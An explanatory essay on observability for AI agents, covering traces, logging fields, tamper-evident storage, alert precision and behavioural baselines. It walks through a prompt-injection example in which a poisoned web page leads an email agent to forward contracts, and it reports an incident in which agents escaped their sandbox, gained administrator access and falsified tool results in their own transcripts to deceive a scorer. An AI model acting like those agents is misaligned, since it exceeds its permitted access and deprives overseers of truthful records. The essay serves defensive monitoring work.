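# Observability for AI systems: behavioural baselines, drift detection and combining signals from independent safety layers

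## What observability means for an AI system

Observability is the ability to work out what a system did, and why, from the records it leaves. Engineers who run software services make this possible by having their programs emit logs, metrics and traces, collectively called telemetry. The *Observability primer* from OpenTelemetry, an open-source framework for producing these records, describes the goal as being able to ask questions about a system without knowing its inner workings, including questions nobody had in mind when writing the code. For AI systems, the questions are mostly about behaviour, such as which text the model acted on, which tools it used and on whose behalf, and whether it behaves the same way this week as it did last month.

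*Observability for AI Systems*, a March 2026 post by Microsoft's security team, gives an example involving two agents, which are language models that act through tools over several steps. An email agent asks a research agent to look something up on the web. The research agent fetches a page in which an attacker has hidden instructions and passes the text back. The email agent treats that text as trusted input, follows the instructions and forwards sensitive documents to people who should not have them. All of this happens without a crash, a failed request or an abnormal health metric.

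The usual metrics miss this because they only measure whether the service responded. Uptime is the share of time a service answers, latency is how long it takes to answer, and the error rate is the share of requests that end in a reported fault. Sending a contract to an attacker takes the same call to the same mail server as sending it to a client, and returns the same success code. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) points out that cloud operators treat a service as healthy if it returns HTTP 200, the web server code for a request that went through, but that for an agent this code is no evidence of a correct result. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of failures in the infrastructure that serves language models, reaches the same conclusion.

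The gap between being available and behaving correctly is older than language models. OpenTelemetry gives the example of a web shop that is up 100% of the time but does not always add black shoes to the basket when a customer clicks on them. The shop's developers can write a test for this, but an agent's developers often cannot write an equivalent one, because nobody can list all the acceptable things an agent might do, and because identical inputs can yield different responses, as Robertson and Kosinski (2025) point out in IBM's *What is AI observability?*. An agent's failure can also appear many steps after its cause. *Towards an Agent Operating System* illustrates this with a stale memory record at step 3 that leads to a failure at step 18.

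Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, define a silent failure as an agent missing its goal without raising an exception, returning an error code or showing a latency spike. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined 1,030 execution traces from seven agent frameworks and confirmed 170 silent failures, about one in six. The traces came from two security-focused datasets, not everyday traffic.

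*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 silent incidents over eight weeks in a single personal-assistant system in continuous use. In one, a logging bug saved an error page in place of source material, and the model wrote the user a confident digest about a platform crisis that had not happened. A person reading the output caught about 70% of the silent failures, while 4,286 unit tests and 827 governance checks kept passing through most of them. Wu counted only incidents that had a silent phase, which partly explains why the tests performed poorly, and the system's own operators classified the incidents. These limitations less easily explain how long the failures stayed silent, which ranged from 13 hours to 60 days.

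Problems similar to Microsoft's hypothetical scenario have been found in real systems. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, describe a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker email the agent instructions to send out a user's sensitive files, without the user clicking anything. They also mention an internal agent at Meta that exposed company and user data for two hours in March 2026 before anyone caught it.

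### Logs, metrics, traces and two additions

A log is a timestamped message about an event. For the email agent, useful logs would hold the user's request, the text the research agent returned, the call to the mail tool and the recipient's address. A metric is a number summed or averaged over a period, such as messages sent per hour or tokens consumed (the word fragments a model reads and writes). A trace is the ordered record of a run, which is one agent's complete sequence of steps on one task. Papers also call a run a trajectory. Each step in the trace, such as a tool call, is a span.

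An investigator who starts from the forwarded documents needs the trace to get back to the web page. Logs alone usually lack context such as where a call came from, according to OpenTelemetry. With several agents, the trace can break even when every agent keeps records. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes a system in which each agent writes its own log. The records fit OpenTelemetry's shared conventions for AI telemetry, but following one request still means joining the logs of every agent it reached.

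Microsoft's approach still uses logs, metrics and traces but changes what they record. A conventional service receives requests with a fixed set of fields, whereas an agent's input is context that the system assembles as it goes, including the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, tool outputs, web pages and emails. Microsoft therefore recommends recording which pieces went into each run, where they came from and how much the system trusted them. In the email case, the records would otherwise show only that the agent obeyed its input, and not that a stranger's web page was among the instructions. Microsoft also recommends using one identifier throughout a conversation, because an attack can unfold over many turns that each look harmless.

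Microsoft then adds two components, evaluation and governance, as it had in *Agent Factory* (2025). Evaluation scores whether the source material supports the agent's answer and whether the agent used its tools correctly. Governance uses the recorded evidence to verify and enforce rules about acceptable behaviour. For the email agent, an evaluation might give a low score to a forwarding action that no user requested, and a governance rule might hold any message that sends attachments to an outside address until a person approves it.

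These additions differ from telemetry because a score is a judgement about a record and an enforced rule is an intervention. Microsoft also sells products for both, which is a reason to treat its taxonomy as a convenient grouping rather than a discovery. However, the wider market has made similar additions. *Agent System Operations* (2026), a survey, finds that most monitoring tools for agents collect metrics, logs and traces and add functions such as evaluation and experiment tracking.

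### From records to detection

The email agent's logs could contain every detail of the theft without anyone knowing it had happened. To find it, somebody has to describe how the agent normally behaves, notice lasting changes in that behaviour, and combine evidence from separate controls that each cover only part of a run.

A behavioural baseline is a statistical description of how a particular system normally behaves, including how much its behaviour varies. Microsoft advises customers to determine what "normal" looks like and to alert on deviations, and its security team suggests tracking tool-call frequencies, retrieval volumes, token consumption and evaluation scores. This is hard to do when an agent's tasks differ from one hour to the next.

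An anomaly is a run or event that is improbable under the baseline, while drift is a lasting change relative to it. Suppose the email agent normally sends two messages per run. If it sends forty in one run on Tuesday and then goes back to two, Tuesday's run is an anomaly. If a model update moves the average from two to three and it stays there, the agent has drifted, although no single run with three messages would look odd. Neither is necessarily harmful, since the forty messages may be conference invitations. A harmful run can also look normal on the quantities the operator tracks. For example, one email sent to the wrong address would not stand out in message counts.

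That is one reason to look at several controls together. A safety layer is a control that can block or flag behaviour, such as an input classifier, a permission check, a network sensor or a monitor that reads the model's reasoning. Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents’ permissions* (2026) describes controls that span identity, permissions, data, endpoints, networks, cloud infrastructure and runtime environments, and warns that an agent with appropriate access can still meet a malicious instruction in an external document. In the email case, the permission check would pass because the agent was authorised. An input classifier might have given the web page a moderate score, and a network sensor might have logged mail to an address that the organisation had never written to before. Neither record would seem urgent alone, but the two would be more suspicious if they came from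 the same run, a minute apart. Signal joining, which security engineers call alert correlation, means linking records that concern the same actor, run or resource. How much it helps depends on whether the layers tend to make mistakes on the same cases.

Observability also involves choosing what to look for, a choice computer security faced decades ago. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, distinguishes two strategies. Signature detection searches for behaviour defined in advance as undesirable, as when a rule blocks web pages containing a known malicious phrase. Such rules are fast and suit known attacks, but in a US defence-research evaluation that Axelsson reviews, the detection rates of signature-based systems fell sharply on previously unknown ones. Anomaly detection instead treats whatever is unusual for the user or machine as suspect.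 It could catch new attacks and abuses of legitimate privileges, but it needs more computing, and a patient attacker can train the detector to accept illegitimate activity as normal.

### Why most alerts are false

Both strategies produce alerts, and four quantities determine how useful an alert is. The true-positive rate is the share of harmful runs that a detector flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless runs that it flags. The base rate is the share of all runs that are harmful. Precision is the share of flagged runs that are harmful, and it is the figure that matters to the person reading the alerts.

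Take a service with 1,000,000 runs a day, of which 10 are attacks, and a detector that catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless runs. It flags 9 of the 10 attacks. It also flags 1% of the other 999,990 runs, which is about 10,000. Precision is 9 divided by roughly 10,009, or about 0.09%: one real attack in some 1,100 alerts. In general, with base rate *b*, true-positive rate *TPR* and false-positive rate *FPR*, Bayes' theorem gives

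precision = (*b* × *TPR*) / (*b* × *TPR* + (1 − *b*) × *FPR*)

Here *b* is 0.00001, so harmless runs outnumber attacks by about 100,000 to one. Lowering the false-positive rate improves precision far more than catching all ten attacks instead of nine, which would raise it only from 0.09% to 0.10%.

| False-positive rate | False alerts a day | Precision, with 9 of 10 attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
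| 1% | about 10,000 | 0.09% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 8% |
| 0.001% | about 10 | 47% |

Axelsson imagined a small computer installation that produced 1,000,000 audit records a day and suffered two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records, so 2 in every 100,000 records showed signs of an intrusion. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. With a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be real. All the anomaly detectors whose published results he compared had false-alarm rates at least ten times higher than the required 1 in 100,000. Those detectors are long obsolete, but the same arithmetic applies to any detector and any kind of event.

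He also worried about how people would respond to false alarms. He took studies of operators in power stations and paper mills to suggest that most people stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false, and he expected a security officer to learn to ignore such a system. He had no experiments from intrusion detection to confirm this. Srikumar and Nguyen report a similar strain in security teams today, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and 71% of staff report burnout. At five minutes per alert, the 10,000 false alerts in the worked example would take over 800 hours a day to read.

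The unit of observation also matters. *Towards an Agent Operating System* says that agents have no settled unit, since a single model call is too fine and a full run takes substantial resources to examine. A false-positive rate of 1% per step is much higher than 1% per run. Over 20 steps, it flags 18% of harmless runs if the errors are independent.

The same limit appears in recent work on language-model agents, with less extreme numbers. Naagarajan and Streif built a detector for failed runs and set it to flag 10% of good ones. When 5% of runs fail, its precision is 0.25; when 1% fail, it is 0.06. Those figures imply that it catches a little under two-thirds of failures. If it caught the same share of attacks, and attacks occurred in ten of every million runs, a reviewer would find one for about every 16,000 alerts. Naagarajan and Streif conclude that such a monitor should rank runs for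 human review, not replace that review. That is a sensible use even for the detector in the worked example, because a run that it flags is about ninety times as likely to be an attack as a run picked at random. This is enough reason to check the run's other records, but hardly enough to shut the agent down.

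## What is recorded and whether the record can be trusted

To check a flagged run, an investigator has to reconstruct it, which is possible only for the parts that were recorded. Microsoft's design guide, *Observability for Generative AI and agentic AI systems*, lists what to record: who made the request and when, identifiers for the conversation and the run, the user's inputs and the system's responses, where retrieved material came from, and each tool call with its name, arguments, permissions and output. The verdict of every safety layer and the versions of the model and its instructions are also worth adding to that list.

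### One run, field by field

Suppose a user, Dana, asks the email agent to find a supplier's delivery terms and reply to the supplier's message. Some fields stay the same throughout the run: Dana's account, the agent's account, conversation c-81, run r-204, model version 5.2 and prompt version 14. The rest of this invented record consists of five spans.

| Span (parent) | Time | Step and arguments | Source and trust of the content | Permission and verdict | Output |
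|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (none) | 10:02:11 | Email agent receives the request | Dana; trusted | Input classifier: 0.02 | Run starts |
| 2 (1) | 10:02:14 | Email agent asks research agent for "supplier delivery terms" | Dana's request; trusted | Allowed | Text from span 3 |
| 3 (2) | 10:02:16 | Research agent fetches a web page | Public web page; untrusted | Allowed; input classifier: 0.41, alert at 0.80 | 900 words of text |
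| 4 (1) | 10:02:31 | Email agent calls the model | Spans 1 and 3; partly untrusted | No check | Decision to send mail |
| 5 (1) | 10:03:02 | Email agent sends three contracts to an outside address | Span 4; partly untrusted | Allowed | Mail server reports success |

Each span carries its own identifier and its parent's, so software can rebuild the order and nesting of the steps. A reader can use the source column to trace the contracts in span 5 back through the model call in span 4 to the web page in span 3.

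The record needs separate identity fields for Dana and the agent because Dana did not choose the recipient. These fields are much less useful when many agents share a login. Before its agents broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI had given many research workloads the same credential for an internal package store, a server from which agents install software. With a shared credential, the account name in the store's access log cannot show which agent made a request.

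For retrieved text, *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recommends recording the document's identifier or web address, its rank in the search results, its author or supplier, its age and a hash of the passage. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from the text, so a different hash later shows that the passage has changed since the agent read it. The paper also recommends recording where outside text appeared in the prompt, because a model is more likely to follow instructions near the end, and checking whether a tool's output has the expected form. For example, an instruction in a field that should contain "true" or "false" is a strong sign of an attack.

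The paper applies this approach to 14 categories of threat, from hidden instructions to model theft. It argues that developers should treat attacks as a normal operating condition and monitor for them after release, as security teams already do on office computers. As a position paper, it proposes what data to collect but does not measure how many attacks that data would reveal.

Trust labels have to stay attached to text as it passes between agents. A logger that labels content by its immediate sender would repeat the email agent's mistake and mark span 4 as fully trusted, because the page's text arrived from another agent. Giving combined text the label of its least trusted part avoids this. But after a long run, almost every context contains something untrusted, so the label no longer distinguishes one run from another.

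Microsoft points out that knowing which permissions were in force helps investigators tell a model's error from a failed control. If the email agent had not been permitted to send attachments outside the company, span 5 would mean that a control had failed. In this case it was permitted to, so the investigator would ask why the permission was so broad and what led the model to use it.

The classifier's score of 0.41 triggered no alert, so a system that logs only alerts would have discarded it. If the same request later produces different behaviour, the operator can use the version fields to check whether somebody changed the model or the prompt in between. Zhang and colleagues also list configuration changes and refreshed search indexes among the sources of drift, so those need version fields too.

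### The OpenTelemetry conventions

Agent frameworks can record this data under different field names. If a team runs one framework that stores the tool's name under `tool` and another that stores it under `function_name`, a search for either field misses the other framework's calls. OpenTelemetry's semantic conventions for generative AI define shared names and meanings for such fields. The names begin with `gen_ai`, as in `gen_ai.request.model` for the requested model and `gen_ai.tool.name` for the tool.

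OpenTelemetry as a whole is mature. CNCF's *Cloud Native Computing Foundation Announces OpenTelemetry's Graduation* (2026), a May announcement from the foundation that hosts the project, describes it as ready for widespread production use. The generative-AI conventions are less settled. Fngi (2026), in *Day 29｜展望：OpenTelemetry GenAI 語意慣例的下一步與生態系演進*, a practitioner's blog post from October, describes them as still experimental, fairly mature for single model calls but unfinished for cooperation between agents. Microsoft likewise mentions proposals to add tasks and memory. Vendors are building on the conventions anyway. IDM's *AI Workflows Get New Visibility from Honeycomb* reports that the monitoring company Honeycomb has integrated version 1.40.0.

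An unfinished standard can cause data to go missing. If a software update renames a field, a dashboard that filters on the old name may lose some data without producing an error, and an operator could mistake the gap for a fall in tool use. Fngi recommends treating field names as a versioned contract, translating them into one set on export, and regularly checking how much of the expected data arrives.

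Adding this recording code to a new agent framework takes engineers a lot of time. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation* (2026) describes a trial in which agents inspect the framework, propose a plan, write the code and check the resulting telemetry with a tool called Weaver, while engineers review the plan and the code. Checking telemetry against the conventions can confirm that a field has the right name and format, but not that its value is true.

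### How long an identifier must last

Suppose the web page had told the email agent to remember that all contracts should go to a certain address for archiving. The agent saves the note on Monday but sends nothing. On Thursday, Dana opens a new conversation, and the agent reads its note and forwards the contracts. If the identifiers end with Monday's conversation, Thursday's trace won't show that the note came from the web page.

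Microsoft therefore recommends that records remain linkable for as long as the agent's persistent memory can carry information forward. One way to do this is to give the memory its own long-lived identifier and label each entry with the run that wrote it. Investigators can then link the Monday and Thursday runs while still treating them as separate.

Memory in this sense includes any place where one run can leave something for another to find. OpenAI reports that on 19 July, agents in a separate evaluation run, using a different model, found material that earlier runs had left in the package store and used it to regain administrator access to the store. Nobody had designed the store as a memory, so an operator who tracked only the official memory would have had no identifier connecting those runs.

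### Where to collect the record

The code that runs the agent is the obvious place to record its behaviour, because the prompt, the model's reasoning and the tool calls all pass through it. An operator can also collect records in the operating system, on the network, or at a gateway, which is a separate server that tool calls must pass through.

| Collection point | What it sees | What it misses | Could the agent alter the record? |
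|---|---|---|---|
| Agent framework | Context, reasoning, tool calls and the results the agent received | What the tool really did | Yes, if the agent can run commands where the logger runs |
| Tool gateway | Arguments, permission decisions and results of calls that pass through it | The model's reasons; actions that bypass the gateway | Only by breaking into the gateway |
| Operating system | Programs started, files opened, connections made | Where an instruction came from | Yes, with administrator rights on that machine |
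| Network | Destinations, times and volumes of traffic | Encrypted content; activity inside one machine | Not from its own machine, though a relay can obscure who sent the traffic |

In Dana's case, only the framework can show that the web page entered the model's context. The gateway can confirm the recipient and the attachments, and the network can confirm that the machine sent several megabytes to the mail server.

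It is becoming easier to collect data from below the application. In October 2026, OpenTelemetry (2026) released the first stable version of a collector that gathers traces and metrics from running Linux programs without changes to their source code. It uses eBPF, a Linux facility for running small monitoring programs inside the core of the operating system. Such a collector would also cover a program that the agent wrote itself, even if no developer had added logging to it.

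A record's independence depends on who controls the machine that produces it. OpenAI reports that agents obtained administrator access to the virtual machine around their sandbox on 9 July, and to an underlying server on 19 July. They could have interfered with a sensor on either machine. Network records had a different weakness. The agents reached the internet through the package store, so their outgoing traffic came from the store's address. OpenAI is now adding sensors on host machines and a common baseline of monitoring for accounts, networks and the software that manages its servers. An agent would have to compromise several of these to remove all evidence of an action.

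### The falsified transcripts

The July incident also provides the best-documented case of agents interfering with their own records. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident over six days at OpenAI's offices and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They took no payment, but OpenAI supplied the data and let them use its models for free in the analysis.

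The agents were taking a test of hacking skill, and many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. They expected an automated scorer to check their transcripts for how they had obtained the answer, so they worked on falsifying the record. No such check existed. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that Wijk and colleagues reviewed (about 7%) contain false tool results. In one of them, a command that should have printed "REAL" appears to have printed "SPOOFTEST".

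Nearly all of the transcripts behind the 7% figure came from a search for agents that had used an unauthorised message board, where the falsification techniques circulated. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in all, so the figure cannot be generalised to all agents in that test, let alone to agents in general. Even for the selected group, it is probably too low, because the language model that searched the transcripts missed several cases that the investigators knew about, and a more thorough falsification would have been harder to find. All the cases they found were small, obvious tests. The investigators argue that if agents had managed something much more ambitious, some intermediate cases would probably have turned up too.

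OpenAI writes in its own report that none of the attempts it observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". Whether this contradicts the 96 transcripts depends partly on whether the graders and monitors read the same transcripts that OpenAI handed over, which neither OpenAI nor the investigators state. If they do, false results reached their logs. Wijk and colleagues guess that a scorer would have used transcripts like theirs, which makes a separate, clean record less likely, but they could not confirm it.

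The word "affected" is also ambiguous. If OpenAI meant that no agent changed an entry after the system had stored it, its account agrees with the investigators' account. They saw many attempts to edit stored transcripts and found none that had succeeded up to 13 July, though they could not rule out a success. OpenAI's sentence would then be much less reassuring than it sounds, because a monitor reading an unedited log would still see a false result. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report when they published, and checking its claims was outside their remit.

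Two features of the case limited the damage, though an operator cannot count on either in future. The transcript showed the preparations for a falsification, so a careful reader could find the point after which the tool results became unreliable. The agents also made no apparent effort to disguise their reasoning, in which they often stated openly what they were trying to do.

### Independent collection and append-only storage

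A record can be wrong because somebody changed it after storage, or because it was false when it arrived. Append-only storage addresses the first problem. Programs may add entries but may not change or delete them, and the system can make violations detectable by chaining hashes. If *e*ₙ is the *n*th entry and *H* is the hash function, each entry's fingerprint also covers the one before it:

*h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁, *e*ₙ)

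Altering span 3 in Dana's trace changes *h*₃, which in turn changes *h*₄ and *h*₅. Someone with full control of the storage could recompute the whole chain, so the operator also needs to copy the latest fingerprint at short intervals to a system with different administrators. An auditor can then recompute the chain and compare it with the copied fingerprints.

OpenAI collected the contents of the message board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator rights over the servers that held it. Wijk and colleagues thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages, partly because they had little reason to, but could not rule it out. A fingerprint stored elsewhere on 13 July would have shown whether anything written up to that date had been changed.

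Chained storage would have preserved the false results in the 96 falsified transcripts unchanged. Detecting them requires a second record from a system the agent does not control. For span 5, the operator would compare the time, recipient and size of the message in the agent's transcript with those in the mail server's log. A disagreement identifies which part of the transcript to distrust, although it can result from a crash or a lost connection as well as from deception.

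The same comparison can measure how much of the record is missing. Wijk and colleagues drew 100 random messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. They concluded that agents in their collection had written well over 95% of the relevant messages, but that the transcripts contained only a little over 90% of the board activity, because most transcripts had small gaps, some caused by system resets. The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them and checked the method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. To compare records quickly, an operator needs to have precise times in all of them beforehand.

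### What recording costs

Complete records are large partly because they repeat the same text. An agent typically passes its accumulated context to the model at each step. If each of 100 steps adds 1,000 tokens, a logger that saves the full context every time stores 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100), or about 5 million tokens, for a run with only 100,000 tokens of distinct material. Storing each piece once and referring to it by its hash removes most of the repetition. This can be the same hash that Zhang and colleagues want for detecting tampering.

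Many operators save money by keeping only a sample of traces, which works well for estimating averages but badly for catching rare events. If an operator keeps a random fraction *s* of runs, the chance of keeping at least one of *k* attacks is 1 − (1 − *s*)ᵏ. The service in the earlier worked example had 10 attacks among its million daily runs. A 1% sample has about a 10% chance of including at least one of them, and a 10% sample has about a 65% chance. Sampling individual spans is worse still. If the system keeps each span independently with a probability of 10%, the chance of keeping all five spans of Dana's run is 1 in 100,000.

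An operator can instead wait until a run ends and keep every run that triggered an alert. That rule would have discarded Dana's run, whose highest score was 0.41. A safer compromise is to keep short fields, such as identifiers, tool names, recipients, verdicts and versions, for every run, and the full text for flagged runs and a random sample. The operator would then have at least an outline of the theft, but probably not the words on the web page.

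Reading the records can cost more than storing them. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of model access in six days, or roughly $300 per transcript. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than the three investigators could read, so they delegated most of the analysis to AI agents. The agents made errors that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice.

The full text is also the most sensitive part of the record, since it contains whatever users typed and whatever the agent opened on their behalf. Microsoft advises teams to agree in advance what they will capture and how long they will keep it, weighing the needs of an investigation against privacy and the law. It also advises them to encrypt the data and restrict access to it. Fngi describes an emerging practice of putting message content in separate event records instead of in a span's descriptive fields.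 An operator can then let engineers see timings and tool names but not Dana's mail, and can delete the content sooner than the rest of the record.

How soon to delete records is hard to decide, because an investigator may need some from long before the alert. Wu's longest silent failure lasted 60 days, so a 30-day limit would have erased its beginning. OpenAI traced its agents' use of the package store back to a file written on 20 April, three months before the alert of 19 July. Long retention also conflicts with users' requests for deletion, because entries in append-only storage can't be removed. The operator can instead encrypt each person's content under a separate key and destroy that key on request. Investigators can still use the fingerprints to verify the order of events, but neither they nor anyone else can read the text, even if an investigation later needs it.

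## How a behavioural baseline is built

Suppose the email agent refused 2 of 100 requests last week and 5 of 100 this week. An agent with a steady refusal rate of 2% would refuse 5 or more of 100 requests about one week in twenty, so the rise may be due to chance. Whether it counts as drift depends on how much the agent's refusals normally vary.

### Variation between identical runs

Some of the variation comes from the model and the machines that run it. A language model chooses each token from a list of probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how much chance enters the choice. Even at a temperature of 0, when the model should always take the most probable token, the same prompt often produces different answers. Hosting services process several customers' requests together, and the grouping can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which changes how it rounds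 them. When two tokens are almost tied, a rounding difference can decide which one the model chooses, and that choice affects the rest of the answer.

Nicholson (2026, *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*) measured the effect in two small models: gpt-4o-mini, which OpenAI serves over the internet, and llama3.1-8b, run on a local machine. The prompts fell into five categories, from vague requests for advice to tasks with strict formatting rules. One set had 20 prompts per category, each run 30 times, and a smaller set had five per category, each run 20 times. Nicholson repeated the prompts exactly, reworded them slightly, or fed the previous answer back in, at temperatures of 0 and 0.7. In the table below, word overlap is the number of different words two answers share divided by the number of different words across both.

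| Model and mode | Distinct answers ÷ runs, temperature 0 | Word overlap, temperature 0 | Distinct answers ÷ runs, temperature 0.7 | Word overlap, temperature 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini, exact repeats | 0.24 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| gpt-4o-mini, reworded | 0.57 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| gpt-4o-mini, answer fed back | 0.20 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| llama3.1-8b, exact repeats | 0.09 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.47 |
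| llama3.1-8b, reworded | 0.27 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| llama3.1-8b, answer fed back | 0.10 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.63 |

A value of 0.24 means about seven different texts in 30 runs. Nicholson treats it as roughly the chance that a second call gives a new answer, but that chance depends on how the runs divide among the texts. Two calls would disagree 37% of the time if 24 of the 30 runs gave one text and the other six each gave a unique text, but nearly 90% of the time if the runs split evenly among seven texts.

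The study has other weaknesses. It counts a harmless paraphrase as a different answer, and Nicholson had not released the data when the paper appeared. Nicholson reports fixing the random seed (the starting number for the model's random choices) on the local machine, which is hard to reconcile with 99% distinct answers at a temperature of 0.7 unless the seed was set only at the start of each batch. Single answers from small 2025 models are also weak evidence of how much a current agent varies over a long run. Still, the basic finding agrees with earlier work that Nicholson cites, including a test in which a 120-billion-parameter model gave identical outputs in only about 12.5% of runs.

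Nicholson calls this variation "baseline behavioural drift", although nothing lasting changes between runs. The rewording results probably matter most in practice, because users rarely send exactly the same words twice.

Agents have more opportunities to vary than a model answering one question. If each of ten steps has an independent 5% chance of going differently, about 40% of repeated runs will differ in at least one step. An operator can measure this variation by running each of perhaps 50 typical tasks 20 times on one version of the agent and recording how much the tool calls, tokens and outcomes vary.

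### From profiles of users to profiles of programs

Computer security researchers faced a similar problem with human users. Dorothy Denning's 1987 intrusion-detection model kept a profile of each user's past behaviour, compared new audit records with it, updated it and reported anomalies. Because people's habits change, such systems usually adapted their profiles slowly and treated abrupt changes as suspicious.

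Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996), in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, instead profiled programs by their system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to do things such as open a file. They moved a short window along the list of a program's calls and recorded which calls followed which. To profile the mail program sendmail, they sent 112 test messages designed to cover its normal uses. These produced over 1.5 million system calls but only about 1,500 distinct patterns, and almost no new patterns appeared after the first 3,000 calls.

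Forrest and colleagues then looked for patterns missing from this record. With a window of six calls, roughly 5% to 32% of the sequences from other programs were abnormal for sendmail. In successful attacks on sendmail and a printing program, the share of abnormal sequences was between 0.3% and 4.2%. They did not test the method on a mail server in everyday use, so they could not report a realistic false-positive rate. Later researchers criticised the method for raising too many false alarms.

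Sendmail was a good subject because its code was fixed, but Forrest and colleagues still planned a separate baseline for each program, software version and configuration. They also noted that the method could never detect an anomaly if every possible sequence appeared in normal use. A language-model agent is closer to that extreme than sendmail was, because it can combine its tools in ways that no developer wrote down. The method would also miss an intruder using somebody else's account, much as message counts would miss a single email sent to the wrong address.

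Commercial security products later combined profiles of people, machines and software accounts under the name user and entity behaviour analytics. A baseline for an AI agent requires the same choices: whose behaviour to describe, which features to measure, how long to watch and how to summarise the results.

### Choosing the unit and the features

An operator can build a baseline for an agent, a user, an organisation or a type of task. Suppose half of an agent's runs are quick lookups, averaging 4 tool calls with a standard deviation of 1, and half are audits, averaging 40 with a standard deviation of 5. The standard deviation measures how far values typically lie from their average. Pooling the runs gives an average of 22 and a standard deviation of about 18. A lookup that makes 15 tool calls is within one standard deviation of the pooled average, although it is 11 standard deviations above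 the average for lookups.

The operator should assign the task type from the user's request. If software infers the type from the agent's actions instead, and an attacker diverts a lookup into copying hundreds of files, the software may classify the task as an audit, for which that much copying is normal.

Most of the features that Microsoft suggests tracking can change for harmless reasons too:

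| Feature | What a change may indicate | A harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Calls to each tool per run | The agent is using a tool for a new purpose | Users are making more complex requests |
| Order of tool calls | Hidden instructions have diverted the run | A developer has rearranged the workflow |
| Amount of material retrieved | Bulk copying of data | An annual audit |
| Tokens per run | The agent is stuck in a loop | The developer's instructions have grown longer |
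| Share of requests refused | An update has changed the model's caution | A new group of users has different needs |
| Evaluation scores | The answers have become worse | The model that does the scoring has changed |

When a model grades an agent's runs, changing the grader can shift every score even if the agent stays the same. The operator therefore needs to record the grader's version and occasionally have the grader rescore a fixed set of old runs.

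### How many runs and how many days

The number of runs required depends mostly on the size of the change that the operator wants to detect. To compare a rate *p*₁ in one period with a rate *p*₂ in another, the usual approximation for the number of runs in each period is

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *z*₁ is 1.96 if the operator accepts a 5% chance of declaring a change when nothing has changed (the significance level), and *z*₂ is 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting a real change (the power). Detecting a rise in the refusal rate from 2% to 3% then requires 7.85 × 0.0487 / 0.0001, or about 3,800 runs per period. A rise from 2% to 4% requires about 1,100, and a rise from 0.2% to 0.3% about 39,000.

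A long baseline reduces the number of new runs needed to detect a change. If the operator has enough history to know the 2% rate almost exactly, about 1,750 new runs are enough to detect a rise to 3%. These figures assume that the runs are independent. If each user contributes 20 runs and the correlation between one user's runs is 0.1, the operator needs 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9 times as many, or about 11,000 per period when comparing two periods with equal numbers of runs.

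The baseline must also cover the ordinary cycles in the agent's work. Even if an agent completes 3,800 runs between Monday and Wednesday, a baseline from those three days would make normal Saturday activity look unusual. An agent that prepares invoices might need a baseline that includes the end of a month. However, a longer period increases the chance that the baseline mixes two versions of the model or its instructions.

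### Summarising normal behaviour

An average and a standard deviation describe the number of tool calls per run badly, because a few runs usually make many more calls than the rest. Quantiles avoid this problem. If 99% of normal runs make 31 tool calls or fewer, an operator who flags anything above 31 will flag about 1% of harmless runs, whatever the shape of the distribution. Estimating such an extreme quantile takes a lot of data, because only four runs in a baseline of 400 lie above it. False alarms also add up across features. If each of 30 independent features has its own 1% limit, 26% of harmless runs would cross at least one.

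Covariance records how features move together. If an agent normally uses more tokens when it retrieves more documents, a run that is high on both may be a large but ordinary job. A run that retrieves many documents and uses few tokens is odder, and could mean that the agent is attaching files without reading them. The Mahalanobis distance *d* takes these relationships into account:

*d*² = (*x* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*)

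where *x* holds the run's features, *μ* their averages and Σ their covariances. With a correlation of 0.9, a run two standard deviations high on both features has a distance of about 2. A run two standard deviations high on one and two low on the other has a distance of about 9, though neither value is extreme by itself. Thirty features require 465 variances and covariances, so a short baseline will estimate many of them poorly. Isolation forests, an alternative method for finding unusual runs, do not need a covariance matrix.

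Transition probabilities give the chance that one tool call follows another. They add frequencies to the record of permitted sequences that Forrest and colleagues kept. Suppose the email agent has fetched a web page 2,000 times and never sent an attachment as its next tool call. A raw estimate would put the probability at zero, which is too confident. If there are ten possible next tools and the operator adds half an observation to each tool's count, the estimate becomes 0.5 / 2,005, or about 1 in 4,000. Dana's run would stand out on this measure because the agent went from the web page to sending three contracts.

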